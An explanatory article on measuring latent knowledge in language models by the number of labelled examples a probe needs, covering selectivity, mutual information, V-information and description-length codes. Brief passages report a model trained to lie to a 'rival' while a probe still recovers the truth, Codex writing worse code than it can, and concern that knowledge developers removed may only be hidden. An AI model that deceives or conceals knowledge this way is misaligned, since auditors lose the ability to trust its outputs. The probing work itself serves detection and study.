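# Measuring latent knowledge by how few examples a probe needs to extract it

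## What does it mean to measure knowledge by the number of examples a probe needs?

People usually test what a large language model knows by asking it questions and marking the answers. This misses latent knowledge, which is information or ability that the model has but does not show in its ordinary answers. To look for latent knowledge, researchers use labelled examples (questions with the right answer attached) either to train a small classifier on the model's internal state or to adjust the model itself slightly. They then check whether the knowledge comes out on questions they have not used. The sample efficiency of extraction is how few labelled examples this takes for a given piece of knowledge and a given quality of answer.

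Suppose Model A reads statements about pairs of cities from a list of a thousand, such as "Canberra lies further south than Perth", and has to reply "true" or "false". Half of the statements are true, and the model's replies are right half the time, which is no better than chance. Its replies alone suggest that it knows nothing about latitude. But a classifier that reads the model's internal state gets nine out of ten new statements right after training on only 20 labelled ones. Those 20 statements mention at most 40 cities, so most of the new statements concern cities for which the classifier never saw a label. The information about their latitudes must have come from the model. Model B also replies at chance, but a classifier on its internal state needs 5,000 labelled statements to reach the same accuracy.

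### Activations and probes

As a model processes a text, each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token (a word or a piece of a word). These vectors are the model's activations, or its representation of the text. In the largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), each vector has 12,288 entries. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from activations while the model stays fixed. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted linear probes to image-recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network and insisted that the measurement must never influence the model.

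For a true-or-false property, a linear probe computes

score = w·x + b

where x is the activation vector, w holds one weight for each entry of x, and b is a single number that shifts the result. The function p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability that the statement is true. Take a toy vector with three entries, x = (0.2, −1.5, 0.7), and a probe with w = (1, −2, 0) and b = −0.5. The score is 0.2 + 3.0 + 0 − 0.5 = 2.7, and the probability is 0.94. Training adjusts w and b, and nothing else, to raise the probability of the correct labels. A text has many tokens, and so many vectors, and the researcher has to choose which to read. Some probes read only the last one. The baseline linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's Gemini models, averages w·x over all the tokens.

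A simple probe can do better than the model it reads because it can use a direction in the activations that the model's own answer doesn't. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), a study of cancer patients' records, points out that the model's answer is also, to a close approximation, a linear readout of its final activation vector. When asked for a prediction, the model scores the record along a direction that nobody fitted to the patients' outcomes, whereas the probe reads the same vector along a direction fitted to the recorded outcomes. In Model A, then, information about latitude lies along a direction that the model's output hardly reflects, and 20 labels are enough to find it.

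Real gaps are often smaller than Model A's. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a task in which an ant follows moves on a grid and the model judges whether a stated final position is correct. The false positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so a position alone did not reveal whether it was correct. On short paths, the model's output scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, and a probe scored 0.70. On paths too long for the model to track silently, the output scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so the model had little knowledge for either to reveal.

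Sometimes a probe does worse than the model's own output. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 labelled questions to build a probe whose direction is the average difference between the activations for correct and incorrect answers. Across 12 models and three tests of knowledge, the probe did worse than the best reading of the model's output in all 36 combinations, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points. But on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it did better than the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. This evidence suggests that cases like Model A are possible but not usual.

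### Learning curves and bits

A learning curve plots a probe's loss on unseen data against the number of training examples. Suppose model A's curve drops steeply within the first 20 examples, while model B's stays near chance much longer and reaches the same level only at 5,000. A researcher who trained both probes on 5,000 examples and compared only the final scores could easily miss this difference.

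The usual loss is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains the reason for using this loss in terms of sending the labels to a colleague who already has the statements, the activations and the probe. Claude Shannon's source coding theorem implies that a code based on the probe's predictions needs about −log₂ p bits for a label to which the probe gave probability p. A probe that always gives 0.5 needs one bit per label, which saves nothing. The toy probe above, with its probability of 0.94, would need 0.09 bits if the statement were true and 4 bits if it were false, because log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

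Now take a probe that gives probability 0.9 to whichever label it favours and is right nine times out of ten. Each hit costs 0.15 bits and each miss 3.3, for an average of 0.47. A thousand new labels therefore cost about 470 bits instead of 1,000. (Adding up the cost of the labels while the probe is still learning gives a description length, which puts the whole learning curve into one number.)

Counting bits also shows why the 5,000 labels Model B needs are much weaker evidence of knowledge. Putting a thousand cities in order from north to south takes about 8,500 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible orders. Twenty true-or-false labels carry at most 20 bits, so they can supply almost none of that. Five thousand labels carry up to 5,000 bits and mention each city about ten times. If Model B's activations merely distinguish one city from another, a probe could work out much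 of the order from the labels. Model B may therefore hold some knowledge of latitude or little more than the cities' names.

### Three procedures called "few-shot"

Researchers use the term "few-shot" for training a probe, for writing a prompt and for fine-tuning a model.

Training a probe on a few examples changes only the probe, so if it works, the information is already in the model's activations, in a form that a simple classifier can read. The model still may not use that information when it answers, and there may be no prompt that would bring it into its answers. Failure is even weaker evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, notes that low accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough to read it. A larger probe might read it, but according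 to *On the data requirements of probing* (2022), larger probes need more data and may learn the task themselves, in which case a high score partly reflects the probe's own learning.

Few-shot prompting involves no training. The user puts worked examples into the prompt before the question. The model's weights (the numbers that training sets) stay the same, but its activations change because it is reading a different text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* made this sense of the term standard for language models. GPT-3 typically had room for 10 to 100 examples, and on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, its accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Zero-shot elicitation uses no examples and no training, and it can fail simply because the request is unclear. For example, "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" doesn't specify the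 format, so even a person might get it wrong.

When a few examples in the prompt help, they show that the model can produce the answer itself, which a probe cannot show. They don't show whether the model learned the task from the examples or recognised something from its training, and the GPT-3 paper makes no claim about which. Examples don't always help. In the cancer study, adding similar patients to the prompt made models predict death less often but did not improve the predictions.

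Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the task, which changes its weights. The GPT-3 paper put the typical number of labelled examples at thousands to hundreds of thousands, but a light run may use far fewer. Success shows that the altered model can do the task. It is harder to tell whether the original model had the ability, since training can bring out an existing ability (elicitation) or supply a missing one (teaching). Comparing models with different training histories can help distinguish the two. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), researchers mixed a small number of problems involving zero into training data that otherwise had none. Both a model with earlier language training and an untrained one of similar size improved, but the untrained model consistently needed more examples. Here "few-shot" refers to examples in the training data, whereas in the GPT-3 paper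 it refers to examples in the prompt.

Comparisons between these procedures are fair only when each gets a similar number of labels. The cancer study used no labels for the zero-shot prompt, five labelled patients per query for the few-shot prompt, and several thousand labelled records for the probe. It therefore treated the probe as a diagnostic tool and did not propose it as a predictor. *In-Context Probing* (2023) gave probes and fine-tuning 200 examples each. The probes were competitive with fine-tuning across tasks and model sizes, although they had up to a million times fewer trainable parameters.

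### An early definition of latent capability

The idea that a little fine-tuning can reveal an ability was already in print in 2021. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer programs. To distinguish a model that cannot write good code from one that can but doesn't, its appendix on alignment calls a model "capable" of a task if it has the capacity to perform it, "possibly latent", and lists sufficient conditions for this. One is that someone can get the model to do the task by prompting, by editing its internals, or by fine-tuning it on a "much smaller" amount of data than was used in pre-training (the first, general phase of training). Another is that the model is capable of a second task that requires being able to do the first.

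Chen and colleagues then defined a model as misaligned if it gives one output where the user would prefer another, even though it can produce the preferred output and can tell when the user wants it. To test Codex, they placed three solved problems ahead of each new one, with either correct solutions or subtly buggy ones. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions, and the gap grew with the size of the model. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Since the same model did better after correct solutions, it was capable of better code. They had weaker support for the claim that Codex could tell when the user wanted correct code, because they assumed that someone could easily fine-tune it to detect the instruction.

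The definition is useful, but "much smaller" is vague. GPT-3 was pre-trained on 300 billion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would use 100 million, or one three-thousandth as many. By that standard, almost any fine-tuning run would count as evidence that the model already had the ability, including a run that taught it something new. The definition tries to exclude such runs by requiring a technique that draws on latent abilities "rather than adding new capabilities", but whether the technique does this is what a tester needs to find out. The definition has "various problems and subtleties", according to a footnote. Testers can avoid choosing a threshold in advance by reporting the number of examples instead of a verdict of capable or not.

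### Presence and cost

Whether a model holds a piece of knowledge is a separate question from how easily someone could extract it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the same kind of data written as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would help a person in the savannah in time. Probing research increasingly examines how easily knowledge can be extracted. Barez and colleagues describe this as a shift from "can we extract it?" to "how easily can we extract it?"

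Whether the knowledge is present matters most to an auditor. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) observes that a model that hides an answer and a model that never knew it can give the same wrong reply. A developer who has tried to remove dangerous knowledge needs to know whether it is gone or only hidden. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained a model that lied to a "rival" on every test about a value given in its prompt, while a probe still recovered the value perfectly. How hard the knowledge is to extract matters more for misuse. Donoway and colleagues point out that bringing out a latent ability may take very little data and computing power, possibly little enough for people with few resources, even where zero-shot tests cannot distinguish it from an absent one.

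How hard it is to extract knowledge from a model also depends on who is extracting it and what they want. An auditor inside the company can read the activations. Someone who has downloaded the weights can also fine-tune the model, whereas a customer of a chat service may have only the prompt. A probe on Model A can sort other people's statements about cities into true and false, but someone who wants a geography lesson needs the model itself to write it. The number of examples measured is also an upper bound. If one probe needs 20 examples to reach 90% accuracy, a better method might need ten.

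## Why do a probe's accuracy and mutual information both fail as measures?

Two simpler measures, a probe's accuracy and mutual information, can't replace counting examples. A probe trained on all the available labels may be accurate only because of what it learned from those labels, as with Model B. Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, doesn't depend on any particular probe, but in theory it is exactly the same for a model's activations as for the text the model was reading.

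### Probes on untrained networks

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained probes to predict each word's grammatical tag from a set of 45, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They probed LSTMs, a design that transformers have since largely replaced in language models. One of the best had been trained to predict words in 63 million sentences. For comparison, they also probed an untrained LSTM with random weights.

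The table gives the percentage of tags that probes on each network's first layer got right. The last column gives the same percentage for a rule that assigns each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

| Share of the probe's training data | Untrained network | Trained network | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.8 | 96.7 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 96.0 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |

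With all the data, the random network came within three points of the trained one. With 1% of the data, the gap was 20 points and the random network did worse than the simple rule. On a harder task with 1,327 tags, the gap also grew, from 8 points to 22.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising. A random network scrambles its input, but its activations still reveal which words are nearby. Given enough labelled sentences, a probe can memorise which tags go with which combinations of words. To check, they trained classifiers to name a neighbouring word from a single activation vector, and the untrained network did better at this than every trained one. So the random network was a real case of Model B, because its activations identified the words and the probe learned the grammar from the labels.

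### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to check for memorising without a second network. A control task has the same inputs and the same set of possible labels as the real task, but the labels are random. For grammatical tags, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word appeared, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. No model could have picked up these tags from ordinary text. A probe that predicts them must have learned them from its own training data. The tag has to stay the same for each word because otherwise there would be nothing to memorise, and every probe would fail on new sentences. They then defined

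selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A control task for the statements about cities could give each of the thousand cities a made-up latitude and label the statements using those latitudes. Twenty labeled statements would leave out most of the cities, so a probe on Model A would stay near 50% on the control task, and its selectivity would be about 40 points. With 5,000 labels, a probe on Model B might learn the made-up latitudes nearly as well as the real ones, and its selectivity would then be close to zero.

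Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model also built from LSTMs. Some of the probes had a hidden layer, which let them combine the entries of a vector in more complicated ways than a weighted sum.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

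All three probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could learn random tags nearly as well. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points and removed much of the probe's ability to learn random ones. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, so a simple probe can still memorise a great deal.

Cutting the probe's training data from about 40,000 sentences to 4,000 or 400 also made probes more selective on grammatical tags, which suggests that the real tags take fewer examples to learn than random ones. The gain in selectivity didn't carry over to a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on (for a subject, its verb), where less data substantially lowered accuracy on the real task. A probe with a hidden layer found the right word 92.3% of the time, against 89.0% for a simpler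 probe, but it scored 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was negative. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the simpler probe couldn't extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure. A researcher who always chose the most selective probe would miss that information.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the probe using word identities, which are easier to recover from the first layer. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

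### Objections to selectivity, and later results

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that selectivity penalises memorising, which is a large part of knowing a language because people learn words one at a time. Pimentel and colleagues also pointed out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which makes the task an odd comparison for real language.

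Performance on a control task also depends on the activations as well as the probe. If the activations make words easy to identify, random labels attached to words are easy to learn. This seems to matter in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where a probe that works through prompting scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. It was the worst of the probes compared by selectivity, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) still recommends using a random control over relying on the probe's loss alone, and shows that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent ways to do this.

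In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) repeated the measurement on 25 models, from BERT (a 2018 model from Google) to the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. Probes for inflection, such as plural or past tense, had high accuracy and a selectivity of 40 to 60 percentage points. Probes for a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") were 80% to 100% accurate on the early layers in English, but their selectivity was close to zero. Selectivity can be close to zero even when a model encodes the base form, because the base form depends almost entirely on which word it is, so looking it up is much like looking up a random label. Linear probes were again more selective than probes with a hidden layer.

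*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked selectivity during the training of two small language models. Scores on the control tasks hardly changed, so for many properties the selectivity curve was the ordinary score shifted down by a constant. For two properties, selectivity rose steadily but stayed negative throughout. Selectivity therefore adds little when a researcher uses one kind of probe to compare training stages of the same model, and a negative value doesn't show that the model has learned nothing.

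A control task rules out only the shortcut it was built to catch, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) needed a different control for this reason. Its probes predict whether inserting an activation vector from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors at the same position. They measured both sets of probes with AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random success above a random failure. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

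### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues also rejected the idea that a good probe should be a weak one. Their argument starts from entropy, which measures how uncertain a label is before anyone looks at the activations:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Here T is the label and p(t) is the probability of each value it can take. For statements that are true half of the time, H(T) is 1 bit. Some uncertainty may remain for an ideal observer who has seen the activations R, and this is written H(T | R). Mutual information is the difference:

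I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so H(T | R) has to be estimated with a probe. A probe's average log loss on new examples is H(T | R) plus a penalty for the gap between its probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, which gives

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's average log loss)

The probe described earlier, with its average loss of 0.47 bits, shows that the activations hold at least 0.53 bits about each label. A larger probe with a loss of 0.30 would raise this lower bound to 0.70, which is closer to the real value. So a researcher who wants to estimate mutual information should use the probe with the lowest loss on new examples, however complicated it is. Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that the structure is in the representation or has "just learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy,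 because for mutual information there is no difference between the two.

Measuring in bits can give a very different result from measuring accuracy. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probed five versions of a model that handles images and text, using questions with four possible answers. The probes for the answer had a selectivity above 25 points in all five versions. But in three of them, the probe's log loss was higher than the entropy of the answers, so the lower bound on mutual information was zero. This can happen when a probe is often right but assigns very high probability to its wrong answers. The highest bound among the five was only about 0.22 bits.

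### Why activations hold no more information than the text

The next step of the argument undermines mutual information as a measure of what a model knows. It relies on the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem which states that processing data cannot add information about anything else. For a text S, a label T and any function f,

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't hold more information about the label than the text does. Pimentel and colleagues then assumed that no two texts produce the same activations. In that case someone could, in principle, work backwards from the activations to the text. This is also a kind of processing, so the text can't hold more information than the activations either. The two amounts must be equal:

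I(T; R) = I(T; S)

The wording of "Canberra lies further south than Perth" determines whether it is true, because the cities' locations are fixed. An ideal observer who knew the map would have no uncertainty left after reading it, so the text holds 1 bit about the label, the most it could hold. The activations of Model A and Model B therefore hold 1 bit too. So would those of a network with random weights, as long as they differed from one statement to the next. Mutual information is defined for an observer who already knows the geography, so it can't measure how much of it the model knows.

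In 2020, the assumption that each text produces unique activations rested on a plausibility argument. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved it for standard transformer language models, before and after training, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). Exceptions exist, but random initial weights and ordinary training have zero probability of producing one. They also compared the activations of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no matches.

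They then recovered texts from activations with an algorithm that tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the observed activation vector, then does the same for each later token. It recovered all 100 test texts from the small version of GPT-2, taking 28 seconds on average for 20 tokens. Trying candidates in random order also worked, but took over an hour. An older approximate method took even longer and recovered none of the texts. All three methods worked from the same activations, so they had the same information and differed only in how efficiently they could extract it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) says that recovery has a single correct answer and the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

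Encryption is a more extreme example. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. If the encryption uses a public key, someone with unlimited time could encrypt every possible message until one matched the intercepted text. The encrypted messages therefore have the same mutual information with the opponent's plans as the originals, although in practice nobody could learn anything from them without the secret key.

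Pimentel and colleagues got results in their own experiments that should be impossible in theory. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of its context. In theory, BERT's activations hold at least as much information, because they identify the word and also reflect its context. But when the researchers estimated information about grammatical tags in eleven languages, BERT was ahead in only five. In Turkish it was 0.13 bits behind. They attributed the impossible results to the difficulty of training probes on limited data. On a task that depends more on context, labelling the grammatical relation between two words, BERT was ahead in all eleven languages, by at most 12%. They acknowledge that BERT may make information easier to extract, but say that "easier" is hard to define and leave this to later work.

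### V-information limits what the observer can do

Xu and colleagues changed the definition of information so that it takes the observer's limits into account. Their measure, V-information, starts with a set of predictors V that the observer may use, such as all linear probes. Then

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X

H_V(Y) = the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach without seeing X

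I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

X can be a text or a set of activations, and Y is the label. V must include predictors that ignore X, so that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information is the same as mutual information. Suppose instead that V contains only linear probes, and the best of them has a loss of 0.47 bits on a set of statements, half of which are true. The V-information is then 0.53 bits. A probe outside V might do better, but that doesn't change the V-information.

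Processing can increase V-information. If V is a set of ordinary language-processing programs, an encrypted message has close to zero V-information about its topic, and decrypting the message increases that amount. A language model can have a similar effect when its layers turn a sentence into activations from which a linear probe can extract the grammar. A random network may preserve the sentence perfectly without making its grammar any easier to extract.

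In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues used V-information to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They noted that replacing each sentence with a unique whole number would give the same mutual information with any property as BERT's activations, but that BERT's activations are obviously more useful. They argued that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing".

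They also used V-information to revisit ELMo's layers. They trained one probe on the word's basic vector alone and another on that vector together with the activations from a later layer. The difference between the two shows what the later layer adds beyond the word's identity. In an ordinary comparison, the first layer was 0.04 bits ahead of the second on grammatical tags. When the probes for both layers also received the word's basic vector, the lead shrank to 0.02 bits. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that part of the first layer's advantage came from words being easier to identify there.

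*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses V-information along with a version for single examples, which is negative when a predictor would have done better by ignoring the input. Xu and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the error in estimating V-information from a sample. The error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and is larger for more complex sets of predictors.

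V-information depends only on the best predictor in V, whether finding it takes 20 labels or 5,000. Hewitt and colleagues state that it does not measure sample efficiency. If the best linear probes on Models A and B both have a loss of 0.47 bits, both models have a V-information of 0.53 bits, however many labels each probe needed.

### Bayesian mutual information limits what the observer has seen

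Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, brought the number of examples into the definition. Their observer begins with some initial beliefs, sees a set of N labelled examples, written d_N, and updates those beliefs. Bayesian mutual information is

I(R → T | d_N) = H(T | d_N) − H(T | R, d_N)

where the first term is the observer's average log loss on new labels without the activations, and the second is the loss with them.

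Suppose that after 20 labels an observer without activations has a loss of 1 bit per statement. With Model A's activations the loss is 0.47 bits, and with Model B's it is 1.2 bits, because the observer has learned false patterns and is confident in them. The Bayesian mutual information is then 0.53 bits for Model A and −0.2 bits for Model B. After 5,000 labels it might be 0.53 bits for both. Unlike mutual information and V-information, Bayesian mutual information can distinguish the two models, but only when it is computed with few labels.

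Pimentel and Cotterell set the observer's initial beliefs so that the measure is zero with no examples. They proved that, under standard conditions, as the number of examples grows, the measure approaches ordinary mutual information if the observer can represent the true probabilities, and V-information if it can't. Whitney, Song and colleagues had made a similar point about learning curves in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020), where they placed mutual information at the limit of infinite examples.

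To try it out, Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on 50 training sets of increasing size, from a single example up to a whole collection of annotated text, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. They used the single most probable setting of each probe, whereas the full Bayesian calculation would average over all possible settings. Their results are therefore learning curves for ordinary probes, measured against a baseline without activations.

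On English grammatical tags, random word vectors started far behind fastText and slowly approached it, much as Zhang and Bowman's random network had approached the trained one. On English grammatical relations, BERT and two related models had negative scores with little data, while fastText's score was positive. Pimentel and Cotterell attributed this to the models' large vectors, which made it easy for a probe to fit accidents of a small training set. Any measure based on few examples has this problem. Even if the model holds the information in a simple form, a probe may need many labels because the vectors are large and its starting assumptions are poor.

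### Is ease of extraction the right target?

All of these repairs measure what a particular observer can extract from a model's activations, rather than what the activations contain. One could see this as a retreat, because an encrypted message contains the same plan whether or not the reader has the key, and what is easy to extract differs between a linear probe, a larger probe and a person with more labels. Pimentel and Cotterell considered it arbitrary to study only information that a linear probe can read. They also criticised earlier work, including selectivity and Voita and Titov's description length, for defining ease through properties of the probe. They preferred to limit the number of examples, which fixes how much the observer knows about the task.

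Hewitt and colleagues treated the choice of predictors as a hypothesis about how the model stores the information. For example, "Model A represents latitude along a single direction" can turn out to be false in a way that "Model A's activations contain the latitudes" can't, because an ideal observer could work out the latitudes from the city names alone. Whitney and colleagues gave a more practical reason to care about how easy the information is to extract, which is that labels cost money.

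The objection that measuring knowledge relative to an observer is a retreat isn't convincing if the alternative is mutual information, which can't distinguish a model that has learned geography from a random network. We still have to choose the observer, though. A result such as "0.53 bits for a linear probe after 20 labels" is informative only if all of its conditions are stated, and a different probe could change it.

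*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) suggests choosing the probe so that it measures how much information the model itself could extract from its activations. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but gives only an upper limit on how much the model actually extracts, which the paper calls the more interesting question. Causal methods also need a limit on complexity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that test whether a network carries out a given algorithm by matching its activations to the algorithm's steps. It proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated.

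Other theorists build the observer's limits into the definition of information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. The measure excludes content that merely looks random to such an observer, like the output of a pseudorandom number generator. Like V-information, it allows computation to create information.

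## How is a learning curve turned into a single number?

Bayesian mutual information takes a different value for each number of labels, so comparing two models with it means comparing two curves. One curve may drop early and level off, while the other drops slowly at first but ends lower. A researcher who wants to rank dozens of models or layers needs a single number for each, and has to decide how much weight to give the first few labels relative to later ones.

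Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *oLMpics*, summarized each learning curve by its highest accuracy and by a weighted average accuracy that gave more weight to smaller training sets. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on ten times as much text, on eight reasoning tasks, such as deciding whether a 21-year-old is older or younger than a 35-year-old. They kept the activations fixed and trained only the small network that turns activations into words, usually on 62 to 4,000 examples. On the age task, the large RoBERTa and one version of BERT both reached 100%, but RoBERTa's weighted average was 98% and BERT's was 82%.

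The weighted average can distinguish models that have the same best score. But Talmor and colleagues could have chosen steeper or flatter weights, and nothing outside the experiment determines which weights are right. Counting bits doesn't require choosing these weights.

### The online code

The earlier explanation of log loss assumed that a colleague already had the trained probe, but Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, drop this assumption. Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She could use a probe to compress the labels, but Bob would need the same probe to decode them. The description length is the total number of bits needed to get the labels to Bob, including those needed to convey the probe.

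Sending the probe's weights would take Alice far too many bits. The default probe in Voita and Titov's main experiment had about two million weights. At 32 bits each, they would take 66 million bits, about 13 times as many as sending all 950,000 labels with no compression.

The online code (or prequential code) avoids sending any weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the design of the probe, its random starting point and the training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels uncompressed. Both of them train a probe on that block, and because they follow the same procedure, they end up with identical probes. Alice uses hers to compress the next block and Bob uses his to decode it. They then train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, and continue in this way until Bob has everything. If the first block has t₁ labels and each label has K possible values, the total is

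L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block)

where the sum runs over the remaining blocks and p is the probability that the current probe gives to the correct labels.

Suppose Alice has 16 labels that record whether film reviews are positive or negative. She sends the first 2 uncompressed, at 1 bit each, and the rest in blocks of 2, 4 and 8. The table compares the activations of three imaginary models. Probes learn quickly on Model C, slowly on Model D and not at all on Model E.

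| Labels in the block | Labels the probe has trained on | Model C (bits) | Model D (bits) | Model E (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 2 × 1.0 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 | 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 | 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| Total | | 4.6 | 10.8 | 16 |

Each entry is the number of labels in a block multiplied by the probe's average loss on them. On a plot of loss against the number of labels, each entry is the area of a rectangle, and the rectangles together make up the area under the learning curve. Each label counts once, at the probe's loss on it when Alice sent it.

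The total depends on the block sizes, though. If Alice sent the first 8 labels uncompressed and then used Model C's probe for the other 8, the total would be 8.8 bits instead of 4.6. Voita and Titov made their first block 0.1% of the data, or about 950 labels, so their codes couldn't distinguish between a property that a probe learns from 20 labels and one that takes 900. Measuring what a probe can do with 20 labels requires starting with much smaller blocks.

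### A nearly unchanged score and a much shorter code

A year earlier, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) had applied the online code to fine-tuning in *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*. They compared a model that reaches 90% accuracy after a hundred examples and then stops improving with one that needs a million examples to reach 90% and then levels off at 92%. The second has the higher final score, but they argued that the first learns in a more desirable way.

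They tested BERT and ELMo on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and sent the answers in blocks of 10,000. Some versions had already been trained on related tasks, including question answering on other datasets. The F1 score in the table measures how closely the model's answers match the correct ones.

| Model | Final F1 score | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.5 | 102.4 |
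| BERT with related training | 87.1 | 31.7 |
| ELMo | 81.8 | 113.0 |
| ELMo with related training | 82.3 | 54.5 |

Related training raised BERT's final score by only 0.6 points but shortened its code by 69%. Much of that reduction came from the first block of SQuAD examples. BERT with related training could compress this block because it already had an F1 score of 62.9 before it saw any SQuAD examples, while ordinary BERT had to send the block uncompressed.

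The table also shows that the measure can favor a model with a lower final score. ELMo with related training has about half the code length of ordinary BERT, although its final score is four points lower. Yogatama and colleagues mention the "catch-up phenomenon", in which a model that starts badly has trouble making up for the extra bits from its early predictions, even when it later predicts better. One remedy is to use whichever model is best for each block, but they didn't do this in their experiments. They also note that code length doesn't account for the model's size or the computing power needed to train it.

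### The variational code

The variational code does send the probe, but only as precisely as the labels require. Before Alice looks at the labels, she and Bob agree on a probability distribution α over the probe's weights. Training produces a second distribution, β, which has a range of plausible values for each weight. The code length is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(label)]

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between β and α, is the number of bits needed to encode the probe, and it grows as β moves away from α. If a weight can take almost any value without affecting the predictions, its distribution can stay close to the original one and add almost no bits. The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels, averaged over probes drawn from β. Training minimises the total, so making a weight more precise is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the labels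 than it adds to the probe.

Voita and Titov used a version of this method that also removes unnecessary units from the probe. On ELMo's first layer, the probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Training on the real grammatical tags left 55 and 35 units, while training on the random tags of a control task left 272 and 260. Hewitt and Liang had to choose the size of their probes by hand, but here training determines it.

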